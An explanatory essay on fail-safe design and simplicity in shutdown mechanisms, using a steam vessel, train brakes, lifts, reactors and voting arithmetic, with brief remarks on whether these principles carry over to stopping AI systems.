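# Fail-safe design and simplicity in shutdown mechanisms, from reactors to AI systems

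## Control systems, protection systems and safe states

A shutdown mechanism is equipment for stopping a machine or process before it does harm. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms all have them, in addition to the much larger systems that run the plant from day to day. Engineers in these industries have long held that a shutdown mechanism should fall into a safe condition when part of it fails, and be simple enough for someone to check completely. People have only recently begun to ask whether these principles also apply to AI systems. The terms needed to discuss them are easiest to learn from one small machine.

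A factory might make its steam with an electric heater that boils water in a closed steel vessel. The vessel normally runs at 8 bar (roughly eight times atmospheric pressure), and its shell can withstand 15 bar. A *control system*, meaning the equipment and software that run a process to get useful output from it, reads the pressure and turns the heater up or down to maintain the supply of steam. A separate device cuts power to the heater when the pressure passes 10 bar, and does nothing else. This device is a *protection system*, which monitors the vessel for danger and brings it to a safe state. Stopping the vessel in this way is called a *trip*.

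The figures are invented, but the arrangement is common. Margetts (1987), in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, quotes a British design standard that requires a protective device against excess pressure on every pressure vessel, except some whose pressure comes from an outside source. The control and protection systems have different purposes. Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A protection system produces no steam and takes no action on most days.

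### From the gauge to the safe state

Any shutdown mechanism has to detect the danger, decide that it calls for a trip, and carry out the trip. The trip then has to leave the machine in a safe state. Each of these stages can fail in a different way.

The vessel's detector is a pressure sensor, together with the thin pipe that connects it to the steam. HSE counts the pipe as part of the sensor, since even a perfect gauge is useless if the pipe is blocked, and advises plants to measure the dangerous quantity as directly as they can. For example, in a chemical reactor with a stirrer, a speed sensor on the shaft will show a normal speed even after the blades have fallen off, but a torque sensor will reveal the loss.

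The deciding part compares the measured pressure with the limit of 10 bar. A relay, an electronic circuit or a small computer can do this. In the 1980s, Margetts was already describing a growing use of programmable controllers for trips.

The vessel's protection system cuts power to the heater by opening a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the supply. Actuators, the parts that carry out the physical action, get less attention than the electronics and probably deserve more, since HSE describes them as frequently the least reliable part of the tripping process. HSE also warns against sending the trip signal through programmable motor-control equipment, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict, when the signal could normally go straight to the final contactor.

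The *safe state* is a condition in which the machine can stay without causing the harm in question. For the steam vessel, this means the heater is off, so the water cools and the pressure drops without further action. A trip should normally hold until a person resets it, because a heater that switched itself back on at 9.9 bar would take the vessel straight back to the limit.

If the vessel instead held chemicals that give off heat as they react, cutting the heater would achieve little. The protection system might have to inject a substance that stops the reaction, or keep cooling water flowing for hours. HSE calls such actions active, in contrast to passive ones such as removing power, and points out that they depend heavily on supplies of electricity, air and water. Those supplies then become part of the protection system and need to be as reliable as the rest of it. How easily something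 can be shut down therefore depends a great deal on the thing itself, and some things, such as an aircraft at cruising altitude, cannot be switched off safely.

### Hazards, faults, errors and failures

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a *hazard* as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For the vessel, the hazard is pressure climbing towards 15 bar with the heater still on. Designers would rather eliminate a hazard than guard against it, but a steam vessel needs pressure to work, so they add a protection system. This creates a new hazard, that the protection system itself will not work, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe of fire-suppression equipment.

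Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday English treats as near-synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard usage. A *failure* is the event in which a system stops delivering the service it should. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error.

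Suppose mineral scale plugs the thin pipe to the vessel's pressure sensor while the pressure is 8 bar. The plug is a fault, but it traps steam at 8 bar against the sensor, so the reading stays correct while the vessel remains at that pressure. Avižienis and colleagues would call this fault dormant. A week later the pressure rises to 11 bar. The sensor still reads 8 bar, which is an error, and the fault is now active. The protection system therefore leaves the heater on, which is a failure. The same terms apply at every level of a system, since the failure of a part is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

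An error does not always lead to a failure. If a protection system has three sensors on three separate pipes and acts on the majority, two working sensors can outvote one that is stuck. Each complete path from sensor through decision to action is called a *channel*, and protection systems for serious hazards usually have several.

A system can also fail with every part in working order. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not describe the system's function adequately. *Verification* addresses the first problem by showing that a system meets its specification. If the specification is "open the contactor within one second of the pressure passing 10 bar", engineers can verify the vessel's protection system by inspecting the design, analysing the logic and running tests. *Validation* addresses the second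 by showing that the specification is the right one for the danger. For the vessel, this includes checking whether 10 bar is low enough, given how much heat the metal still holds after the power goes off, and whether the shell can still withstand 15 bar after twenty years of corrosion.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. They don't claim this for validation, which depends on assumptions about the world around the machine, and they say that stating those assumptions is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering. Simplicity therefore makes a protection system easier to verify, but it doesn't establish whether a setting such as 10 bar is right.

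### Two failure rates

A *demand* is an occasion when the protection system is needed. For example, the vessel's controller might jam with the heater at full power, or an operator might close the steam outlet by mistake. If demands come no more than about once a year, engineers rate the protection system by its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), which is the chance that it does not act when needed.

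An operator could do the same job by switching the heater off by hand when an alarm sounds. HSE assumes that a person in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. It allows a rate of one in a hundred at best, and only where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training.

The pfd of a piece of equipment depends on how often it is tested, because dormant faults accumulate between tests. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance that an undetected dangerous failure has already happened grows with time, until a test reveals it and someone repairs it. If such failures arise at a rate λ, the chance that one is present at time *t* after the last test is about λ*t*, as long as λ*t* is small. The average over a test interval *T* is about λ*T*/2. If the vessel's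 protection system has one hidden dangerous failure every 50 years, the same hardware has an average pfd of about 1 in 100 with a full test every year and about 1 in 20 with a full test every five years.

This assumes that the test finds every fault, which it may not. HSE's inspectors observe that some components cannot be given a real test. A canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for example, works only once.

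The opposite of failing to act when needed is a *spurious trip*, a trip when there is no danger. On the vessel, a loose wire might make the sensor's signal jump and cause a trip, leaving the factory without steam for the morning. HSE classes the component failures that lead to such trips as "safe failures", and they are safe in the narrow sense, but they still cost money. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes the shutdown systems of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. An unnecessary trip there means that coal or gas plants have to start up to meet demand for electricity, at significant cost, but a failure to trip could be catastrophic.

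Engineers have to judge a protection system by both its probability of failure on demand (pfd) and its rate of false trips, because either is easy to improve by worsening the other. A heater with its power permanently disconnected has a pfd of zero, but it can never be used. With several channels, engineers set the trade-off by choosing how many must signal danger before the system shuts the heater down. Suppose the vessel has three independent channels, and at any moment each has a 1 in 100 chance of being unable to signal danger and a 1 in 100 chance of signalling it falsely.

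| Channels that must signal danger before the heater goes off | Chance of no trip when needed | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Any two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single channel would score 1 in 100 in both columns, so the two-out-of-three rule improves on it in each. HSE gives this kind of voting as an example of tolerating random sensor faults. Having several channels also makes testing easier. The original text of the General Design Criteria for US nuclear power plants, held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires that no single failure disable the protection function and that operators be able to test channels independently while the reactor runs.

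All the figures in the table are valid only if the channels fail independently. If one cause can disable all three, the 1 in 1,000,000 figure is wrong.

### Why the protection system stands apart

Engineers normally keep the protection system physically separate from the controller because of the same worry about shared causes. Controller failure is one of the things the protection system guards against. For an ordinary control system, HSE does not let a plant claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about one every 11 years). It counts such a failure as part of the sequence that starts an accident and gives the controller no credit as a safeguard.

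With a dangerous controller failure every 11 years and a protection system that misses one demand in 100, the vessel's pressure would rise unchecked about once in 1,100 years. A designer might save money by connecting both systems to the same pressure sensor. If the reading then stuck slightly below 8 bar, the controller would keep adding heat to raise it, and the protection system would never trip because it received the same reading. The same fault would create the demand and disable the protection. If only a tenth of the controller's dangerous failures happened this way, pressure would rise unchecked about once in 100 years, more than ten times as often. A calculation that treated the two systems as independent would miss almost all of that increase.

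This is a *common-cause failure*, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines for nuclear plants as the concurrent failure of two or more components or systems caused by a single event. Besides sensors, the two systems can share power supplies, cables and maintenance crews, and HSE asks plants to identify each such overlap and deal with it.

Separation also keeps the critical part small. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual practice as separating the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that deliver general functionality, so that as little as possible needs the highest level of assurance. At Darlington, a separate computer runs the reactor, and each of two shutdown systems has three channels of its own. Lawford and Wassyng report that without formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification), even a minor change to the shutdown software requires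 another expensive round of testing and review. Repeating that process for every adjustment to the controls would probably be impractical.

How separate the control and protection systems need to be depends on the danger. The NRC allows them to share some components in a power reactor, provided that if one of those components fails, the remaining equipment still meets every requirement for the protection system. The NRC's separate guidance for research reactors and other non-power nuclear facilities is based on the principle that most can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without any such separation.

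Engineers can justify trust in an aircraft's flight computer because they understand its design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand machine learning that well, where a system's behaviour emerges from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. If nobody can give strong assurance for an AI controller, safety depends more on whatever can stop it. The steam vessel had a pressure gauge and an obvious safe state, but it is much less clear what to measure in an AI system, or in what state it could remain without causing harm.

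## What fail-safe means

Suppose the wire to the steam vessel's contactor breaks. If the contactor needs current to stay closed, a spring pulls it open, the heater goes off, and the factory has no steam until an electrician fixes the wire. If the contactor needs current to open, the heater keeps running, and nobody learns about the break until someone tests the wire or the pressure passes 10 bar and the heater fails to shut off.

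A mechanism is *fail-safe* when its design makes a stated set of failures lead to the safe state. A contactor that needs current to stay closed is fail-safe for a broken wire, a dead power supply and a burnt-out coil, but not for contacts that a heavy current has welded too firmly for the spring to separate. The term therefore doesn't mean much until someone names the failures and the safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IAEA likewise treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

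The NRC includes such a list in its rules for power reactors. Criterion 23 of its design criteria, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or one shown to be acceptable "on some other defined basis". This applies if the system is disconnected, loses electric power or compressed air, or is exposed to extreme heat or cold, fire, steam, water or radiation. These conditions are only examples, but they are all physical. They do not include a wrongly set pressure limit, which no arrangement of springs and coils would protect against.

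A safe state is a state of the machine being controlled, a point that Stolte and colleagues credit to Hermann Kopetz, who works on real-time computing. For the vessel, a cold heater is a safe state, but a blank screen on the protection computer is not.

### A locked door and some neighbouring terms

Fire and theft call for opposite responses when the electric lock on an office door loses power. A *fail-safe* lock opens, so people inside can get out during a fire, which may well cut the power. A *fail-secure* lock stays locked, so a thief can't get in by cutting the power deliberately.

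The definition still works as long as someone also names the hazard. An office can usually avoid the conflict by having the lock control only the outside handle, while a mechanical handle on the inside always opens the door. A power cut then leaves the door safe against both fire and theft. A prison can't use this solution because the people who need to escape a fire are the people the door has to hold, so staff have to unlock the doors with keys. Even the fail-safe lock is fail-safe only for loss of power. If a relay sticks and keeps feeding current to the lock after the fire alarm sounds, the door stays locked.

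Reliability concerns how often something fails, whereas "fail-safe" describes what happens when it does. Avižienis and colleagues list reliability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system. A lock that loses power twice a week and opens every time is fail-safe but very unreliable. Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs. A second contactor in series with the vessel's first one gives the protection system another way to cut off the heater if one set of contacts welds shut. But if both contactors need current to open and share a power supply, one blown fuse disables both.

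A *fail-silent* component produces no output after a fault. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) treats fail-safe as stricter, requiring the function to also switch to a safe state. On the vessel, a dead trip computer sends no signal, and whether that is safe depends on what the contactor does when it receives no signal.

Engineers use these words loosely. Stolte and colleagues list about twenty publications on automated vehicles that use them without defining them, and also found contradictory uses in other fields. Möller and Hansson, for example, use "fail-safe" for a system "designed not to fail" and "safe fail" for one that fails harmlessly. By their definition, a fail-safe contactor would be one designed not to break, which is nearly the opposite of what most engineers mean.

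Computer scientists define fail-safe more formally. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) takes its definition from a 1999 article by Gärtner, who separated *safety* (the system never reaches a bad state) from *liveness* (it eventually does something useful). A fail-safe system keeps safety under a fault but may lose liveness, as when traffic lights all turn red because something has gone wrong. A replicated database can do the opposite and keep answering every request, even though some answers may be out of date. Gärtner calls a system that keeps both properties *masking*, because users never notice the fault, but he notes that masking is possible for only some kinds of fault.

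The traffic lights also show that a safe state can depend on people. No two drivers get conflicting green lights, but after twenty minutes of red, some drivers will probably start to cross anyway.

### Energy to run, none to stop

Engineers usually make a mechanism fail-safe by having it run only while it receives a continuous supply of energy or a continuous signal. If that is lost, a spring, gravity or stored pressure stops the mechanism. This is called "de-energise to trip". It works well because many failures remove energy, including broken wires, stopped pumps, leaking pipes and blown fuses. If any loss of supply causes a trip, the designer doesn't have to foresee each of these failures separately.

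George Westinghouse, an American engineer, built a train brake that was not fail-safe, then one that was. In his brake of 1869, the driver sent compressed air from the locomotive down a pipe to push the brakes on, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, a drop in the pipe's pressure puts the brakes on. The pipe is under pressure whenever the train is running, and it fills a reservoir of air on each car. A valve on the car keeps the brake cylinder empty as long as the pipe's pressure is at least as high as the reservoir's. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, its pressure drops below the reservoir's, and the valve sends the reservoir's air into the cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If a coupling snaps and the hoses part, the pipe loses its air and the brakes go on in both parts of the train.

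In 1889, the crew of an excursion train near Armagh, Ireland, divided the train on a hill. Its brakes needed suction from the locomotive to hold, so the rear carriages were left with only a hand brake, and they rolled back into the next train. About 80 people died, and Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains the same year.

Westinghouse's automatic brake is still not fail-safe against every failure. A closed tap between two cars traps air pressure in the cars behind it, so they never receive the signal to brake. A parked train also slowly leaks the air that holds its brakes on, so crews have to set hand brakes.

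Lifts developed in a similar way. In the 1850s Elisha Otis hung a platform so that the pull of the rope kept a large spring bent. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and pushed catches into toothed rails on either side. Modern lifts respond to speed instead, because a car can also descend too fast with its ropes intact. A thin rope travels with the car and turns a wheel called the governor. If the car descends too fast, weights on the wheel swing outwards and jam the rope. As the car keeps descending, the jammed rope pulls wedges against the guide rails, and the car's weight tightens them. This needs no electricity, but it does need the thin rope, so designers add a switch that cuts the motor's power if that rope breaks. Springs then apply the motor's ordinary brake, which needs an electric current to stay open.

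In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system opens a set of circuit breakers. This cuts the current to the magnets, and gravity pulls the rods into the core within a few seconds. A rod can stick on the way down, so the NRC requires designers to allow for stuck rods and to provide a second, independent means of controlling the reaction that works on a different principle. Boiling-water reactors insert their rods from below, so they use stored pressure to push them up against gravity. The valves that release this pressure open if they lose power or air.

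The rods stop the chain reaction, but that alone doesn't make the reactor safe. Radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first, and removing it usually takes pumps. A spring can't store enough energy to run them for days. The NRC instead requires the cooling systems to work with either on-site or off-site power alone, even if a component also fails. At Fukushima in 2011, the rods went in as intended, but the tsunami then knocked out the emergency power for cooling, and three cores melted.

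A *dead man's switch* applies the same idea to a human operator. A train driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and letting go applies the brakes. The designers assumed that a driver who collapsed would release the pedal. But at Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs held the pedal in position, so the train sped up and derailed. Many railways now also require the driver to respond to a prompt every minute or so, which an unconscious person can't do.

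A *watchdog timer* similarly requires a computer to keep sending a signal. The timer counts down from, say, half a second, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the count runs out and a separate circuit restarts the computer or cuts the power to whatever it controls. Repeated resets are better evidence that the program is running than a steady voltage would be, because a faulty component can easily get stuck at one voltage. But the resets only show that some part of the program is running. If one routine keeps resetting the timer while another calculates the wrong pressure, the heater stays on. Under some proposals, AI chips would likewise stop working if their licence was not renewed.

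Some protective devices are designed to need power to act, because acting at the wrong time is itself dangerous. A car's airbag should not inflate on the motorway because a wire has come loose, and a system that floods a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire can suffocate anyone inside. Since these devices do nothing when they lose power, designers work to make sure they have it. An airbag stores enough electricity to fire after a crash has destroyed the battery, and the car regularly checks the circuit and lights a warning lamp if it finds a fault. These measures make up for much of the protection lost by relying on power, but the checks help only if somebody responds to the lamp.

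### Refusing by default

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, set out a principle of *fail-safe defaults* for computer security, which they credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The principle is that a computer should refuse access to a file unless a rule explicitly grants it, rather than allow access unless a rule forbids it.

Part of their argument is that administrators of a large system will overlook some files, and if the default is refusal, those files stay closed. They also argued that a mistake in a rule that grants access will usually lock out someone who is entitled to it, and that person will complain. A mistake in a rule that forbids access lets in someone who shouldn't be there, and this can go unnoticed for years in normal use. The contactor is similar, because people at the factory notice at once when a broken wire turns the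 heater off, but not when a broken wire leaves it on.

A locksmith would call this arrangement fail-secure, since the door stays shut. Saltzer and Schroeder could call it fail-safe because they were guarding against unauthorised access. Refusing a doctor access to an unconscious patient's record can also do harm, so many hospitals let staff override the refusal in an emergency and review the override afterwards.

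### The arithmetic of voting

A drawback of de-energise-to-trip designs is that every loose wire stops the machine. Voting among several sensors reduces these unnecessary shutdowns, and its effect is easy to calculate as long as the sensors fail independently.

Suppose the steam vessel has *n* pressure sensors, and the heater shuts off when at least *k* of them signal danger. The system misses a demand when at least *n* − *k* + 1 sensors miss it, leaving fewer than *k* to signal. It trips spuriously when at least *k* sensors signal falsely. Let *p* be the chance that a sensor misses a demand, and *q* the chance that it signals danger when there is none. The table sets both to 0.01.

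| Sensors that must signal danger | Chance of a missed demand | With *p* = 0.01 | Chance of a spurious trip, with *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | *p* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | *p*² | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of two | 2*p* − *p*² | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A one-out-of-two system fails to trip only if both sensors miss the demand, so the probabilities multiply. A two-out-of-two system fails to trip if either sensor misses it, so the probabilities roughly add. The pattern is reversed in the spurious-trip column, because one false signal trips a one-out-of-two system, while a two-out-of-two system needs two.

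A two-out-of-three system fails to respond to a demand if at least two sensors miss it. Each of the three possible pairs has probability *p*²(1 − *p*) of being the only two to miss, and all three miss with probability *p*³, for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.000298. A one-out-of-two system misses about a third as many demands, but it trips spuriously about 67 times as often. If an unnecessary stop is expensive, the third sensor is probably worth buying.

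Relays can take the vote without a computer. Each sensor can hold a relay closed while the pressure is normal, and the current to the contactor can pass through the contacts of relays A and B, B and C, or A and C. Current flows as long as at least two relays are closed. A broken wire to one relay counts as one vote for danger and leaves the heater running, while a loss of power to all three turns it off.

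Fail-safe sensors and voting reinforce each other. Suppose a designer changes the wiring so that nine in ten previously hidden failures now produce false danger signals. Each sensor is wrong as often as before, but *p* drops to 0.001 and *q* rises to 0.019. With two-out-of-three voting, the chance of a missed demand falls a hundredfold, from about 3 in 10,000 to 3 in a million. The chance of a spurious trip rises a little under fourfold, to about 1 in 1,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a technician can repair a sensor as soon as it gives a false signal.

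Testing also changes the probabilities of failure. When a technician takes one of the three sensors out of service, the system must count it as a vote for either danger or normal. If it counts as a vote for danger, either of the other two can cause a trip, and the vessel's figures are those of a one-out-of-two system. If it counts as a vote for normal, both of the others must signal danger to cause a trip, and the chance of a missed demand rises to about 2 in 100. The NRC requires that removing a channel not take a reactor's protection system below its minimum redundancy, unless the operator can show that the system is still reliable enough.

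### When stopping is dangerous

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that stops on the track after a fault. The stopped train is in a fairly safe state, and the railway can take it out of service. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, because it still has to reach a runway if its flight computers shut down.

Because stopping is itself dangerous, machines like this have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a failure. Stolte and colleagues found that authors disagree about how much has to keep working. Some expect full service to continue, while others require only a core function that lasts long enough to reach a safe state. A separate term, *fail-degraded*, describes a system that performs its function less well after a failure. An airliner that loses one of its two engines can fly on the other, but the crew heads for the nearest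 suitable airport.

A machine that must keep running after a fault needs more equipment than one that can safely stop. Two computers that compare their answers can detect that one of them is wrong, and that is enough if the machine has a safe state to go to. If it has to keep going, it also needs a way to determine which answer to follow. With three computers, the two that agree can outvote the third. After that failure only two are left, and voting can't settle a disagreement between them. Another option is to hand over to a simpler backup controller.

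The standard of proof is also higher. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation regulators don't expect a catastrophic failure in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no worse than about one in a billion per hour. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Carmakers face a similar problem as they remove the driver, who used to take over when the electronics failed. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* gives the example of a lane-keeping function that should still meet the car industry's strictest safety level after at least one fault.

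A hospital ventilator has no safe state either if the patient cannot breathe without it. Its designers provide a battery, a loud alarm, and a valve that opens to the room if the machine fails, so that a patient who can breathe a little can draw in air. Anyone else needs a nurse to squeeze a bag by hand. The ventilator can therefore be only partly fail-safe, because these patients depend on someone being close enough to hear the alarm.

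In a power grid, disconnecting one part can endanger the rest. A protection relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line, but the current shifts to neighbouring lines and can overload them. In August 2003, a sequence of such disconnections cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. When generation falls short, grid operators disconnect blocks of customers to prevent a larger blackout.

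For many machines the choice is less stark, because they can stop safely if they stop in the right way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has brought itself to a halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterwards.

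A heavy centrifuge could coast for several minutes after a category 0 stop, whereas a category 1 stop uses the motor to slow it down. A robot arm holding an engine block might need a category 2 stop, since its motors keep the block from falling, though it could also have brakes that lock when the power goes off. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1, so the power must eventually go off. A category 1 stop depends on the motor and its electronics working for a few more seconds, and they may be the parts that have failed. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

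## What makes a shutdown mechanism simple

An electrician could build the steam vessel's protection system from a pressure switch and a contactor. A programmer could build one from a laptop that reads a digital gauge, graphs the pressure and sends the contactor a command over the factory network. Both systems would cut off the heater at 10 bar, but most people would call only the electrician's simple. Because the two systems do the same job, the extra complexity of the programmer's comes entirely from its design.

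In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) define *problem complexity*, the complexity of the job itself, as the complexity of the simplest version of the system that is still complete and accurate. *Programming complexity* is the complexity of a particular implementation. The pressure switch and the laptop solve the same problem, but the laptop has far more programming complexity.

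Wassyng and colleagues conjecture that complexity is conserved, meaning that no design can have less programming complexity than the problem complexity of its task. A design that seems to have less must leave out part of the task. If the vessel is also dangerous when its water runs low, for example, a lone pressure switch isn't a simpler solution, because it ignores that danger. The conjecture is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a good way to measure either kind of complexity. It is probably most useful as a reminder to ask where the complexity went when someone claims to have removed it.

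### Splitting a program and separating a system

Programmers usually divide a complicated program into modules, each small enough for one person to understand. Suppose a single computer both runs the vessel and trips it. Its program has one module to read the pressure, one to adjust the heater, one to draw the display, and a ten-line module that trips the vessel when the pressure passes the limit. The reading module reports pressure in kilopascals, so the limit in the trip module is 1,000 (10 bar). Later someone changes the reading module to report in bar, which suits the display. When the pressure reaches 11 bar, the trip module compares 11 with 1,000 and leaves the heater on. Nobody could find the mistake by reading either module alone, even though both are short.

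Wassyng and colleagues argue that modules generally make the parts simpler but the interactions between them more complex, because someone has to put the pieces back together. They describe an application with three layers, in which more than 80,000 functions in the middle layer could call three functions in the database. In the top layer, which was specific to the company, only five could. Most of the complexity came from how programmers had built the middle layer rather than from the task. Wassyng and colleagues agree that a program without modules would be worse, but modules don't make the task any smaller.

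Separating safety from control has a different effect, because the two parts barely interact. If the vessel's trip has its own sensor, computer and wire to the contactor, editing the display can't change the trip's units. The conservation conjecture implies that the two systems together are at least as complex as the combined one, and the controller may be almost as complicated as before. But the trip, which has to work when the controller fails, now has a much smaller task than the whole system.

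Wassyng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for radiotherapy machines. A doctor would enter the largest dose a patient may receive, and a separate device would monitor the radiation to make sure the machine did not exceed that dose. The device would have no connection to the software that controls the machine or to the billing system.

They also report that some makers of nuclear control systems want to weaken the separation, mainly to save money. In their view, this would bring complexity back into the shutdown system without making the controller much simpler.

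### Why stopping is a smaller task than running

Separation would achieve little if stopping a machine were as complicated as running it. The vessel's protection system only has to compare a reading with a limit, whereas the controller has to keep working out how much heat the factory's steam supply needs. Water takes time to warm up and cool down, so a controller that heats at full power until the gauge shows 8 bar will overshoot. The controller has to reduce the heat early, by an amount that depends on how much steam the factory is using, without making the pressure swing back and forth around the target. It also has to be able to reverse every adjustment.

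The control and shutdown systems of a nuclear reactor differ in a similar way. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the control system has to hold power steadily at the highest level that keeps every measured quantity within its limits. Most shutdown algorithms only compare a reading with a fixed limit. Others correct for sensor calibration, handle simple delays, or add *hysteresis*, which means that a signal goes off at a lower value than the one at which it comes on. This keeps the signal from flickering when a reading hovers around the limit.

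A trip is also easier to specify because it runs to completion. Once the vessel's contactor opens, the protection system needs no further logic until someone resets it. If it could cancel a trip, its designer would have to specify when to do so, how long to wait first, and what should happen if the pressure rose again halfway through. In Canadian nuclear plants, a shutdown normally cannot be cancelled once it starts, and designers allow exceptions only when the extra logic is minimal.

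All this applies to a trip that leaves the machine in a state that needs no further action. A reactor still needs cooling for days after the rods go in, and regulating pumps and water levels for that long is much closer to control.

Shutdown systems also have fewer connections. Wassyng and colleagues expect a nuclear plant's shutdown system to have fewer than a hundred inputs, fewer than a hundred outputs, and only a few operator commands. At Darlington, the shutdown systems have about 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, while the control system has more than 500,000.

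Wassyng and colleagues warn against reading much into these counts, which they use only to show that the programs differ greatly in size. Critics have documented many problems with lines of code as a measure of complexity, although the alternatives seem no better. Inferring a task's complexity from a program's length is even riskier, because it assumes that the program isn't much longer than it needs to be. A twelvefold gap is probably too large for programming style to explain, but the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The Darlington shutdown software is simple only by the standards of nuclear plants, since even 30,000 lines would fill 600 pages at 50 lines a page.

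### Simple enough to check

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder list *economy of mechanism*, keeping a design as small and simple as possible, alongside fail-safe defaults among their principles of computer security. They consider it good advice for any system, but especially for protection, because ordinary use rarely reveals security flaws. Finding them requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which is practical only if there isn't much to examine. Faults in a shutdown mechanism can also go unnoticed until it is needed, so they call for the same kind of search.

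Certifiers need a more definite rule because they have to decide whether a particular device counts as simple. For aircraft electronics they use DO-254, an industry standard from 2000. The US aviation regulator's guidance on applying it, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), classes a custom chip as simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure "correct functional performance under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and as complex otherwise. The equivalent European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, has almost the same wording. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, also bases the distinction on how feasible it is to verify a device.

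The FAA lists features to consider when judging whether a chip is simple, including how many functions and interfaces it has and whether its parts are independent of one another. For digital circuits, the list also includes the number of separate clocks and possible states. The FAA gives no numerical thresholds. A manufacturer has to justify calling a chip simple, but has good reason to try because simple chips need much less documentation.

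The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a stricter rule that relied on testing alone. Under its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2012), guidance for staff who review digital protection systems, a system was "sufficiently simple" if engineers had tested every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states, and had checked all the outputs each time. If a system passed, the plant did not have to plan for a common-cause failure of the software.

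The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) still allows exhaustive testing. The tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change from one state to another, and they must be run on a system that accurately represents the one the plant will install. The NRC also states that digital systems generally cannot be fully tested, apart from a few relatively simple designs.

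The vessel's voting relays could meet this standard. Three sensors that each signal either danger or normal can produce eight combinations of signals, and the relays have no memory, so eight tests cover the logic. If the trip holds until a person presses a reset button, the button doubles the input combinations to 16. Each must be tested with the system tripped and not tripped, which makes 32 cases.

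A computer that reads the three pressures as numbers is much harder to test. If each reading can take 4,096 values, there are about 69 billion combinations, and trying a thousand of them a second would take over two years, even ignoring the order in which they arrive. Many engineers would still call the program simple. DO-254's approach allows this, because engineers can combine tests with an analysis showing that the program only compares each reading with one limit.

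The claim that simple devices are easier to check is partly circular if "simple" means that someone can check the device completely. The claim is more informative if "simple" means having few of the features that engineers can count beforehand, such as inputs, states, clocks and interfaces. That definition leaves open whether having fewer of them makes checking easier, and by how much.

### Short programs, large platforms and difficult physics

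A very short program can be hard to check if parts of it run at the same time. Suppose the vessel's sensor reports pressure in hundredths of a bar, and a small computer stores each reading in two memory cells that can each hold a number from 0 to 255. The left cell counts in units of 256, so the computer stores 7.67 bar as 2 and 255 (2 × 256 + 255 = 767), and 7.68 bar as 3 and 0. One routine updates the cells, left then right, while another reads them and compares the result with the limit. If the pressure rises from 7.67 to 7.68 bar and the second routine reads the cells when only the left one has changed, it gets 3 and 255, or 10.23 bar, and the computer trips the vessel at a normal pressure.

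The program might look simple because it is only 20 lines long, but a test would reveal the fault only if the two routines collided in the instant between the updates. The FAA's questions about clocks and independence would help a reviewer find the fault. A single routine could avoid this complexity by reading the sensor, comparing the value and acting on it in a fixed order.

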